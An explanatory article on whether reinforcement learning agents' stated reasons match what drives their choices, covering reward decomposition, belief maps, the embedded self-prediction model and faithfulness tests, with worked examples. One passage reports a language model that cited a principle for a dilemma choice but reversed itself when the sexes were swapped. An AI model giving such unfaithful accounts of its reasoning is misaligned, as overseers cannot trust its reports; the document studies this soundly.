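# Whether a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Stated Reasons Match What Drives Its Decisions

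## What a stated reason for an agent's choice is, and when it is faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and steer simulated vehicles. Most such agents now run on neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why the agent made a particular choice, such as turning left. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to supply the reason. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Their methods produce things that look like reasons, but whether these are the agent's reasons is a separate and harder question.

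### Values and preferences in a small game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues tried out explanations in a toy game called Cliffworld. The agent moves north, east, south or west on a grid. Gold bars earn it 10 points, one treasure chest earns 1 and another 15. It loses 10 points for a cliff and 20 for a monster (or 2; the paper's text and map caption give different numbers). Cliffs, monsters and treasure end the game.

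Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits this game. The state is the information the agent receives about its situation, here the cell it stands in. An action is a move, and the reward is the points that follow. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.99, which Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the large treasure three moves away counts for 0.99² × 15, or about 14.7 points. At γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

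The Q-value of an action puts these together. It is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent learns estimates of these values from experience. A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't need to look ahead when it moves, because the estimates already summarize expected future rewards, but this also makes its choices harder to explain. Some agents instead learn a policy directly, which suits continuous controls such as steering.

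An agent prefers *a* to *b* when Q(s, a) > Q(s, b). Suppose it rates East at 25 and South at 15, with no discounting. The eastern route may pass a gold bar worth 10 on the way to a treasure worth 15, while the southern route has only the treasure. But the same values could also come from a version of the game where moves sometimes slip. Both routes then offer gold and treasure, but going south carries a two-in-seven chance of falling off a cliff before reaching either, with a penalty of 10 (5/7 × 25 − 2/7 × 10 = 15). In that version, the agent prefers East to avoid a fall, not to get the gold. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) write in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that bare values "provide little insight" into an agent's reasoning.

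*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves with a small example that the future an agent's estimate is based on can't always be worked out from its Q-values alone. In the example, two different paths from the start each earn a total of 2, so a Q-value of 2 at the start fits either one. Letting the agent keep playing shows which path it takes, but if the agent is badly trained, its later play may not match its estimates.

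People usually want a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why East and not South?" This requires a criterion for what counts as the answer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers one for intended outcomes. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under the other action would make that action just as good. In the first Cliffworld story, putting gold on the southern route too raises South's value to 25, so gold was the reason. In the second story, guaranteeing gold still leaves South worse than East because the agent can fall, but guaranteeing safe footing makes South just as good. The criterion also distinguishes aims from side effects. A robot surgeon whose patient dies in the operation did not intend the death, because making death certain without surgery would not have made withholding surgery any more attractive.

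### Faithful, plausible, sound and useful

People praise explanations for several qualities and often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two of these in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It is an opinion piece on language processing, but its definitions have proved useful in other fields. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision, so an agent's stated reason is faithful if it names what in fact drives the choice. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing.

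An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A second program trained on explanations written by people will learn to write similar ones, whatever the agent is doing. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn against such rationalizations because the trust they produce isn't grounded in the agent's decision process. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. They had a language model explain agents in Crafter, an open-world game of gathering and crafting, without checking its claims. The explanations scored 0.99 for fluency, but when the researchers used them to predict what the agent would do in altered situations, the predictions were right 14% of the time.

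Soundness is a narrower, arithmetical property, and the definition comes from Lin and colleagues. Their explanations list the features on which two actions differ in their forecast consequences, and give each feature a weight. The explanation is sound if the weighted differences add up exactly to the gap between the two Q-values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

In the first Cliffworld story, "gold +10, treasure 0" is sound because the gap is 10. Lin and colleagues regard a sound explanation as a certificate for the preference. But "future reward +10" is also sound, and the reader learns nothing from it, which is why the choice of features matters so much.

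An explanation can be faithful to an agent's decision and still be wrong about the world. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained one Cliffworld agent with HRA, an older method that learns a separate value for each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type, then adds the values to choose a move. When this agent stood directly below the treasure, it walked into the wall until the game timed out, because its sums included gold it would never collect. An explanation built from those sums correctly identifies what drove the choice, even though the reward they predict is wrong. A faithful explanation can therefore report a bad reason, which is useful to someone looking for faults in the agent.

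How useful an explanation is depends on who wants it and why. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent may not help an ordinary user decide when to trust the agent. They want usefulness measured by what people do after reading an explanation, not by how well they say they understood it. An explanation's form does little to guarantee its usefulness. In a user study reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with contrastive ones, which described the policy by reference to a known second policy. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when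 they were longer.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves, even though every highlight misrepresents what the system relied on.

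A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody makes for an agent trained without regard to being explained. Other agents have workings that are open by design, for instance because their policy is a short set of rules. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified, and they would hold such systems to the same tests as any others rather than assume they are faithful by definition.

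### Three kinds of test

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says these tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will pass for every model and input, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. Asking people whether an explanation seems right can't replace these tests, because people who could tell would not need the explanation. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for the field, also warns that relying heavily on human ratings can shift attention to persuasiveness.

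The easiest test is to check that the parts of the account add up to the agent's whole preference. If they do, and the agent computes its Q-values from those parts, the account describes quantities that went into the choice. But the sum doesn't show how the agent would react to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a family of methods, including the popular integrated gradients and SHAP, that divide a network's output among its inputs so that the shares sum exactly to the difference from some baseline. For reasonably rich networks, and without further assumptions, a user who sees only the shares may do no better than guessing at questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output.

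A one-input example shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is 0 when the input is 0, rises to 12 when the input is 3, and falls to 10 when the input is 5. Measured from a baseline of 0, the input of 5 gets a share of +10, which exactly matches the total change in output. Yet raising the input slightly above 5 lowers the output. For questions of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs.

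An intervention tests a stated reason by changing something and observing the decision. If a Crafter agent supposedly made a stone pickaxe to get iron, researchers can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. Kim and colleagues use the result to classify each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive. Written reasoning can be tested the same way. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that reason in text before deciding whether to intervene, compares decisions made after the full reasoning, after reasoning cut short, and after neutral filler. The filler is included because a model may depend on having some text there, whatever its content.

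Interventions come closest to showing what caused a choice, but a single intervention can mislead. Suppose an agent values going east at 25, of which 10 comes from gold, and going south at 12. If the gold is removed, the agent still goes east, because 15 is more than 12. Someone who watched only the action would wrongly conclude that gold was not a reason, although it made up most of the original gap. The altered situation also has to make sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that one earlier method of altering cases produced medically inconsistent cancer patients. They also object to changing only one thing at a time, because that misses reasons that work in combination.

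The remaining approach is the simulation test, which asks a reader, human or machine, to predict what the agent will do in a new state. Mayne and colleagues have the reader predict twice, without the explanation and then with it, and score the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of a reader's prediction errors that the explanation removes. A reader who predicts 80% of a model's answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it scores 0.3. The baseline matters because this reader could already predict most of the answers. Across 18 language models explaining their own answers, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations carried information. But 5% to 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four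 men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

An explanation can predict an agent's actions well without being faithful, so good prediction is only partial evidence of faithfulness. If gold in Cliffworld always lay beside a cliff, "this agent likes cliff edges" would predict a gold-seeking agent's moves very well, but it would fail once someone moved the gold. A reader may also predict well from general knowledge of the task. For this reason, Kim and colleagues trained three Crafter agents with different preferences (one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, one avoids fighting) and tested whether explanations captured the particular agent. Gyevnar and Towers add that a reader may easily guess the next action and still know little about a plan hundreds of moves long.

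### Why agents are harder to explain than image classifiers

A program that labels photographs makes each decision separately, based on what is in the photograph. An agent's action, however, may earn nothing now and still be right because, in Barto's phrase, it "sets the stage for a large reward later". In Cliffworld, the best route to the large treasure goes around a range of cliffs. A saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that the output is most sensitive to, might highlight the cliffs at any step along this route. It could look much the same for an agent avoiding the cliffs and for one heading for the gold among them. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such methods may reveal which features influenced an action, but do not show how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what follows.

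A move's consequences also depend on the agent's later choices. Going east is worth 25 only if the agent then picks up the gold and continues to the treasure, so an explanation of one move is partly a forecast of the moves after it. The HRA agent at the wall failed in this way, because each of its forecasts assumed later behaviour that never happened. Yau and colleagues conclude that the expected consequences have to be recorded while the agent learns. Others think people can learn most of what they need by carefully probing a finished agent.

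### Four views on where faithful reasons come from

On the first view, designers should build agents so that their explanations draw on the quantities behind their choices. An agent can learn separate values for named parts of its reward, or record the outcomes it expects. In the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model of Lin and colleagues, the agent computes its Q-values from forecasts of its own future.

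A second group explains the trained agent from outside, without changing it. They find out what affects its decisions by altering its inputs, measuring its sensitivities or searching for the smallest change that would flip a decision.

Others hold that an explanation should be given in words and at a level of detail its listener can use, and they judge its success by what the listener can do after hearing it.

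In the newest approach, the agent is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before choosing an action. Researchers hope that the written reasoning helps produce the choice.

These are views about methods, and one researcher may hold several. Finale Doshi-Velez co-wrote both the reward decomposition paper that introduced Cliffworld and the user study that found contrastive explanations were not much help. Kim and colleagues have a language model write for the listener but let it keep only the claims that hold up under external probing.

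## The case for recording reasons during training: reward parts and expected outcomes

Ordinary Q-learning reduces an agent's experience to one number per action in each state. Some researchers think the details behind that number have to be saved while the agent learns, because they are hard or impossible to recover later.

Juozapaitis and colleagues trace the loss of information to the reward. The designer of a task often knows that its reward has several parts, but the agent normally receives only the total. In the strategy game Dota 2, for example, the reward for one well-known agent combined more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth. They propose giving the agent the parts as well. Yau and colleagues make a stronger claim, about the future that an agent expects. They write that the information for explaining it "must be collected in conjunction with training the agent",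 and they offer a proof that no method applied afterwards can explain it.

### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition starts with a list of named reward types. In Cliffworld, the types are cliff, gold, monster and treasure, so stepping onto a gold bar earns the agent (0, 10, 0, 0) instead of a plain 10. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type, written Q_c, which forecasts future reward of type *c* alone. To choose a move, it adds the forecasts and takes the action with the highest sum:

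Q(s, a) = Q_cliff(s, a) + Q_gold(s, a) + Q_monster(s, a) + Q_treasure(s, a)

The goal is still to earn as much total reward as possible, but the explanation can now use the same numbers the agent adds up when it decides.

These numbers are easy to get wrong. After each move, a Q-learning agent shifts its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With four Q-values, "best" could mean several things. HRA, the method whose agent got stuck at the wall, uses a different best action for each reward type, even where the agent can't follow them all. Another method, drSARSA, uses whatever move the agent makes next in training, including random exploratory moves. Its parts are consistent because they all assume the same behaviour, but that behaviour includes exploration. Beside a cliff, they may include penalties for random falls that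 the finished agent would never have.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule called drQ. It finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, and then updates every part as if the agent will take that action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward of type *c*, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. They prove that each part converges to the amount of that reward type the optimal policy earns. The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule.

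The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so Juozapaitis and colleagues tested some on Cliffworld, where they could compute the right answers exactly. The average error in the parts fell to nearly zero with drQ and drSARSA but stayed large with HRA. However, this was an easy test because the networks were linear, with one input per grid cell, which makes them little different from a table.

### The smallest sufficient reason

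Once an agent has these parts, a reward difference explanation (RDX) can show why it prefers action A to action B by subtracting each part of B's Q-value from the same part of A's. The explanation is sound by construction because the differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values. Erwig, Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*.

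Suppose an agent is landing a spacecraft and prefers action A to action B, with these differences:

| | Safe landing | Low speed | Leg contact | Fuel | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +5 | +3 | +1 | −4 | −1 | +4 |

The advantages total 9 and the drawbacks 5. Explaining why A wins doesn't require all five figures. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the drawbacks. Safe landing, the largest advantage, is worth 5, which only equals the drawbacks, so one advantage isn't enough. Adding either low speed (for a total of 8) or leg contact (6) would be enough. Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the pair with the larger sum, so the MSX is safe landing and low speed. A program can find it by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the drawbacks.

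They also define a set called MSX−, which shows why the explanation needs every advantage it lists. MSX− is the smallest set of drawbacks that adds up to more than the total of the MSX without its smallest advantage. In the example, that total is 5, and no such set exists because the drawbacks total exactly 5. If the fuel difference were −6 instead of −4, fuel alone would exceed 5. The explanation would then be that A wins on landing and speed, and that a safer landing alone would not have been enough because of the fuel A burns.

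Erwig and colleagues tested how short such explanations can be in a grid game where an agent collects fruit and random lightning can kill it. They used nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In the vast majority of comparisons, the advantage from a single type was enough to outweigh all the drawbacks. For example, when the agent preferred moving right over moving left, one fruit contributed an advantage of 0.14 against total drawbacks of about 0.12. Explaining its preference for right over up took three fruits, with a combined advantage of 0.22 against drawbacks of 0.20.

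An MSX proves which action has the higher Q-value, but it leaves out some of the reward parts that add up to that value. In the spacecraft example, it omits leg contact and distance, although both affect how far A is ahead. If A has no drawbacks, both sets are empty, and the reader learns only that the agent rates A at least as high as B on every part.

### The future behind an estimate

A reward part shows what kind of reward an agent expects, but not how the agent expects to get it. Yau and colleagues therefore split the Q-value by future states. Alongside each Q-value, their agent stores a belief map, H(s, a). For every state and action the agent might reach later, the map records the expected number of visits, discounted in the same way as reward.

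The agent updates both after every move, with rules of the same form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a⁺) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. In both rules, a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state.

In a simple example, a corridor runs from A to B and then to a treasure worth 10, which ends the game. α is one half, there is no discounting, and every value starts at zero. The first game starts at B. The agent steps to the treasure, so its Q-value at B rises to 5, and the map for B records half a visit to B. The second game starts at A. When the agent steps to B, its Q-value at A rises to 2.5, and the map for A records half a visit to A and a quarter of a visit to B. Multiplying visits by rewards gives 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which equals the Q-value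 at A. The quarter visit correctly records how much the treasure has contributed to the agent's estimate so far, though it is a poor forecast, since anyone going down the corridor is certain to pass B.

Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds after every update. If R gives the reward for each state and action, then multiplying H(s, a) by R entry by entry and summing the results gives Q(s, a). The proof is by induction. The two sides agree at the start because both are zero. If they agree before an update, they also agree after it, because multiplying the update rule for H by the rewards and summing gives the update rule for Q. The theorem requires that H and Q are stored in tables and start at zero, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

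Deep networks start from random values, so the proof fails at its first step. In the deep version, a separate network learns the map and can make its own errors. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that it could then attribute a false intention to the agent, and that someone might "correct" the agent needlessly or even harmfully as a result. With tables, the map records exactly where the Q-value came from, but the method still differs from reward decomposition. The agent never uses its belief map to choose actions, so deleting the map would not change any move.

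They tried the maps on three standard tasks. In a simplified blackjack game, the player held 10 and the dealer showed 7. The map for taking a card showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. They also trained a blackjack agent badly, on a small fixed set of past games. Its map showed that it stopped drawing too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust.

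In cart pole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. When the researchers ran the finished agent, it followed the same path every time, but the map showed visits spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attributed this difference to their division of the cart's positions and speeds into 162 coarse bins, which meant that states that looked identical to the agent could lead to quite different futures.

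In the third task, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. At first the map overlaid several possible routes, but as the journey went on it showed only the shortest one. Comparing the best and second-best actions at one point revealed two different routes that were equally good. With a deep network, the comparisons were fuzzier but looked similar. For tables, Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that the maps matched the Q-values. For deep networks, their evidence is mostly pictures that look sensible, which is much weaker.

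### Does the proof rule out explaining an agent afterwards?

Yau and colleagues base their proof on the game in which the agent goes up or down twice. Going the same way both times earns 2, while a mixed route earns 1. Because the Q-value at the start fits either route that earns 2, they conclude that post-hoc explanation of this kind is impossible whenever a task has more than one optimal policy.

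But an explainer may have much more than that one value to work with. Suppose the explainer can see the Q-values in every state and knows where each move leads. After going up, the agent rates up at 2 and down at 1, so it will go up again. After going down, it will go down again. The explainer can therefore fully answer the question "what would happen if it went up instead of down?" Only the first move remains open, because the agent is indifferent between the two options. An explainer who can run the game doesn't even need the Q-values. Yau and colleagues also mention a cruder method, which does fail here. It predicts an agent's future from how other agents with similar Q-values behaved.

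A narrower version of their claim holds even with full access. Suppose one compulsory, unrewarded step comes before the first choice, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value. One agent discovers the upper route first and learns from it that the compulsory step is worth 2. It then explores the rest and learns that going down is just as good, but training ends before it updates the compulsory step again. A second agent does the same with the routes swapped. Both finish with identical Q-values and, if they break ties in the same way, make identical moves. No amount of questioning or replaying can then tell them apart, even though their belief maps for the compulsory step contain different routes.

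Whether this matters depends on what counts as a reason. If a reason is the experience that produced the estimate, the two agents have different reasons, and only a record made during training can show the difference. But they have the same reasons if a reason is whatever would change the agent's choice now, since both would respond identically to any change in the game.

The record is more valuable when an agent's estimates are wrong, because what happens in play then differs from what the agent expected. Replaying the HRA agent would show it stuck at the wall, but only the separate gold value would show why. Simulating many hands from the badly trained blackjack agent's position would give the true odds of going bust, but the agent stopped because of its mistaken estimate of those odds.

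Later methods can produce expected outcomes for agents that have already been trained. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) takes a policy as given and learns the expected outcome at each time step after an action, up to a fixed limit. The outcome can be a reward or an event the user chooses. This counters the impossibility claim when the question is what the policy will bring about, but it doesn't recover the history of the agent's own estimates.

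The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, by Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, stays closer to those estimates. Their agent distributes power-supply vehicles among three areas before an accident causes an outage. Each of four extra networks estimates the Q-value assuming the next accident is of one particular type, and uses the agent's own network to value everything after that. The method leaves the agent unchanged, and the extra networks can learn during its training or afterwards. Tsuchiya and colleagues call the method "completely post-hoc", but in their experiment the networks learned alongside the agent, which raised training time from 19.5 to 107.1 seconds. They list training the networks efficiently after the agent has been trained as future work.

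The results also show that a small percentage error in the networks' estimates can be much larger than the agent's preference between two plans. The agent chose to send 15 vehicles to each area. The four networks averaged 1.4098 for this plan, 3.5% above the agent's own Q-value of 1.3614. But the agent was almost indifferent between this plan and one that sent 20, 15 and 10 vehicles. Its Q-values for the two plans differed by 0.0004, while the networks' averages differed by 0.0208, about fifty times as much. The networks ranked the plans in the right order and gave a sensible trade-off, in which the alternative protects the first area better but leaves the third short. However, a reader would still think the agent clearly preferred the plan it chose.

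### Labels, and splitting a value by time

Methods that explain actions by their expected outcomes have multiplied. In one group of such works, Saulières counts 16 that describe expected states and 10 that describe expected rewards. Both approaches place heavy demands on the task. Towers notes in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025) that belief maps require a complete list of states, with continuous quantities divided into bins. This is practical for blackjack but not for a video game's screen. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping human concepts instead, so that the explanation for a chess move could be that it will lead to a pinned knight. Reward decomposition needs an environment that provides its reward in parts. Towers says most don't, although support is growing.

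A language model can now do some of that labelling. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), the model reads the code of the reward function used in training, picks out the meaningful components and rewrites the function to return them separately. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) show readers the reward parts together with a summary of the agent's behaviour in decisive states.

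Splitting a value by time avoids the need for labels altogether. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the idea with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. Temporal reward decomposition replaces each number with a list, one entry per time step:

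Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes earn 4 before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner, which the two totals alone could never reveal.

The agent learns each entry from the one before it in the next state's list. For example, the reward it expects three steps from now should equal the discounted reward it will expect two steps ahead after its next move. It learns the first entry from the reward it actually receives, and the final entry covers all reward beyond the last separate step. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the total, in the usual way, but the entries did not converge to the right values. Each entry needs its own training signal because the entries can add up to the correct total even when they are individually wrong.

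They applied the method to existing agents for the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with lists covering up to 40 future steps. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. Because these agents count each reward as at most 1, the entries can be read as probabilities. The predicted timing was precise for the next two rewards and spread over several steps for later ones. The lists also allow a separate saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the map for the next step's reward centred on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. In the submarine game Seaquest, the list for "fire" showed an early reward and the list for "wait" showed a slightly later one. The lists did not differ after that, apparently because the agent predicted that it would fire soon in either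 case.

Training ran only about 10% slower, and the new agents scored at least as well as the originals in an example run on each game, with 399 against 387 in Breakout. Each new agent learned from an original agent's stored games, was trained to imitate its choices, and then played for another four million steps. Its Q-values were close to the original's but did not match exactly. The lists are therefore part of how the new agent decides, but they are only an approximation for the original agent, which was the one to be explained.

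## Agents that choose by predicting their own future: the embedded self-prediction model

Splitting an agent's reward into parts can explain a choice only in terms of what earns reward. In many games the only reward is a single point for winning, so there is nothing to split. Someone watching the agent would rather hear about the things that lead to a win, such as damage to an enemy base. In Lin and colleagues' embedded self-prediction (ESP) model, the designer picks those things, and the agent learns to forecast them and chooses its actions based on its forecasts.

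### Why the forecasts have to be inside the agent

An accurate forecast of what follows an agent's choice may not explain why the agent made it. Suppose an agent landing a spacecraft prefers its main engine to its left engine, and a separate program that has tracked its flights accurately forecasts a slower landing with the main engine than with the left. The slower landing may not be why the agent prefers the main engine. Its network may respond only to the craft's tilt, and an upright craft also tends to land slowly.

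Lin and colleagues argue that a contrast between forecasts soundly explains an agent's preference only if the agent uses those forecasts to form it. A 2018 method by van der Waa and colleagues simulates what happens after each action and compares the outcomes, which can be impractical or impossible. Lin and colleagues criticize it because the agent doesn't use the results to make its decision. The belief maps of Yau and colleagues have the same weakness, since the agent stores them but never uses them.

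An ESP agent has no other route to a preference. It first produces a list of forecasts for each action, Q_F(s, a). A learned combining function, C, then turns the list into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Two actions with identical forecasts always get the same Q-value, so the agent can prefer one action to another only if their forecasts differ. Reward decomposition is a special case in which the forecasts are the reward parts and C adds them up.

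### Forecasting something other than reward

Each forecast is a general value function (GVF), an idea that Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011. It is a Q-value with reward replaced by any feature F that a program can measure at each step:

Q_F(s, a) = expected value of F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

If the feature is fuel burned, and the craft will burn one unit now and one in each of the next two steps, the forecast at γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97.

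Lin and colleagues use two kinds of feature. An indicator is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, so its GVF forecasts how long the condition will hold, such as how many steps a cart will spend near the edge of its track. A delta feature is the change in a quantity from one step to the next, so its GVF forecasts the total change to come, such as how much speed a craft will lose.

They also give a method for choosing features in a new task. The designer takes some features from the variables that describe the state or make up the reward, and adds others for how the episode ends. For the spacecraft, the features are distance to the goal, velocity, tilt, whether each leg is touching the ground, use of the main and side engines, and whether the craft lands safely.

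The model would be pointless with some choices of features or γ. If reward is the only feature, its GVF is already the Q-value, so C is unnecessary. The agent could still learn well, but its explanation for every choice would be "more future reward". If γ is 0, the forecasts reduce to the features' present values, and the model becomes an ordinary agent with hand-designed inputs.

### Training an agent to forecast itself

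An ESP agent's forecasts and its policy depend on each other. Suppose the agent forecasts little damage to its southern base because its current policy sends defenders there later. If learning then changes C so that the agent no longer sends them, the forecast becomes wrong, although nothing in the game has changed. Correcting the forecast changes the Q-values, which may change the agent's later choices again. Lin and colleagues recognized that this mutual dependence might make training difficult.

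The ESP-DQN algorithm is a variant of DQN, a standard way to do Q-learning with neural networks. One network makes the forecasts and a second computes C. The agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes tries a random one. It stores every move with the reward, the feature values and the next state, and learns from random batches of these moves.

The values it learns towards come from older, frozen copies of both networks. For each stored move, the frozen copies pick the action a⁺ with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. The two networks then get separate targets, where a minus sign marks a frozen copy:

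Target for the forecasts: F + γ Q_F⁻(s′, a⁺)

Target for the Q-value: r + β Q⁻(s′, a⁺)

The forecasts therefore describe the policy that the agent currently estimates to be best, not its random exploratory actions. The discount β for reward can differ from γ, but Lin and colleagues set them equal, at 0.99 in two control tasks and 0.9999 in a long strategy game. They refreshed the frozen copies every 6,000 steps in the strategy game, and moved them slightly towards the current networks at every step in the control tasks.

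The algorithm uses the error in the Q-value to update only the combining network, and treats the forecasts as fixed inputs. Ordinary training would use that error to update both networks. A forecast labelled "damage" could then change to represent something else that helped to predict reward, and people reading the explanation would still think it meant damage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes this danger in a related family of networks. A concept bottleneck model computes its output from a layer of units, each trained to predict a named concept. Almudévar and colleagues point out that a unit can predict its concept well and also carry other information, so the label may not cover everything the unit contributes. They add a training penalty that pushes each unit to keep only the information relevant to its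 concept.

ESP-DQN's separate updates remove one cause of the problem, because errors about reward never directly change the forecasts. But the forecasts can still carry unintended information. If the damage forecast is always slightly too high when the opponent is saving money, the combining network can learn to use that error as a sign of the opponent's savings.

### When the circle settles

Lin and colleagues prove that training succeeds in a simplified version, ESP-Table, which stores the forecasts for every state and action in a table. ESP-Table sorts these forecasts into a finite number of cells, so that nearly equal forecasts normally share a cell. C is a second table, with one value per cell.

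The theorem needs the usual Q-learning conditions on exploration and learning rates, as the drQ proof does. The sorting must also be stable, so that a small enough change in a forecast does not move it to another cell.

The most demanding condition, Bellman sufficiency, requires the forecasts to distinguish any two choices that differ in value. An agent in Cliffworld that forecasts only gold would fail it. A route to gold and then treasure would have the same forecast as a route to gold and then a monster, so C would have to give them the same value. The condition must hold for every set of forecasts the agent could have during training, which makes it hard to check in advance.

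If these conditions hold and the frozen copies stay fixed long enough between refreshes, the policy converges to the optimal one, and the forecasts come within any chosen margin of the correct values for that policy.

The proof relies on freezing the copies, which temporarily removes the circular dependence. While the copies are frozen, the policy behind the targets doesn't change, so each forecast eventually stays within one cell. After that, every update to a given cell of C has the same average target, so C converges too. Each refresh is then one approximate step of value iteration, a classical procedure that converges to the optimal Q-values. Once the errors are smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, the policy stops changing, and further refreshes only make its forecasts more accurate.

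Lin and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the copies refresh after every update, as they effectively do in ordinary Q-learning. Like the standard proof for Q-learning, the theorem does not cover neural networks. Their proof also assumes there is only one optimal policy. In the game where going up twice and going down twice earn the same reward, an agent could keep switching between the two, and a forecast of "moves upward" would have no single correct value.

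### Dividing a preference among the forecasts

If C multiplies each forecast by a fixed weight and adds the results, those weights directly give a sound explanation. But fixed weights may be too simple for good play. Extra defenders matter a lot when a base is about to fall and very little when nobody is attacking it, so the combining network has to be nonlinear.

Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to score the parts of a network's input. It compares the input with a baseline, and Lin and colleagues use the forecasts for the less preferred action as that baseline. The method moves in a straight line from the forecasts for the less preferred action, x_B, to those for the preferred one, x_A. Along the way it measures how steeply C rises or falls with each forecast, and the average slope becomes that forecast's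 weight:

wᵢ = average of ∂C/∂xᵢ at x_B + α(x_A − x_B), as α goes from 0 to 1

For example, let C be the product of two forecasts, x₁ × x₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 2 | Q = 6 |
| Action B | 1 | 4 | Q = 4 |
| A minus B | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Weight | 3 | 2 | |
| Contribution | +6 | −4 | +2 |

The slope of x₁ × x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. On the way from B to A, x₂ falls steadily from 4 to 2, so the average slope is 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which rises steadily from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Multiplying each average slope by the change in its variable gives +6 and −4, which add up to the true gap of 2.

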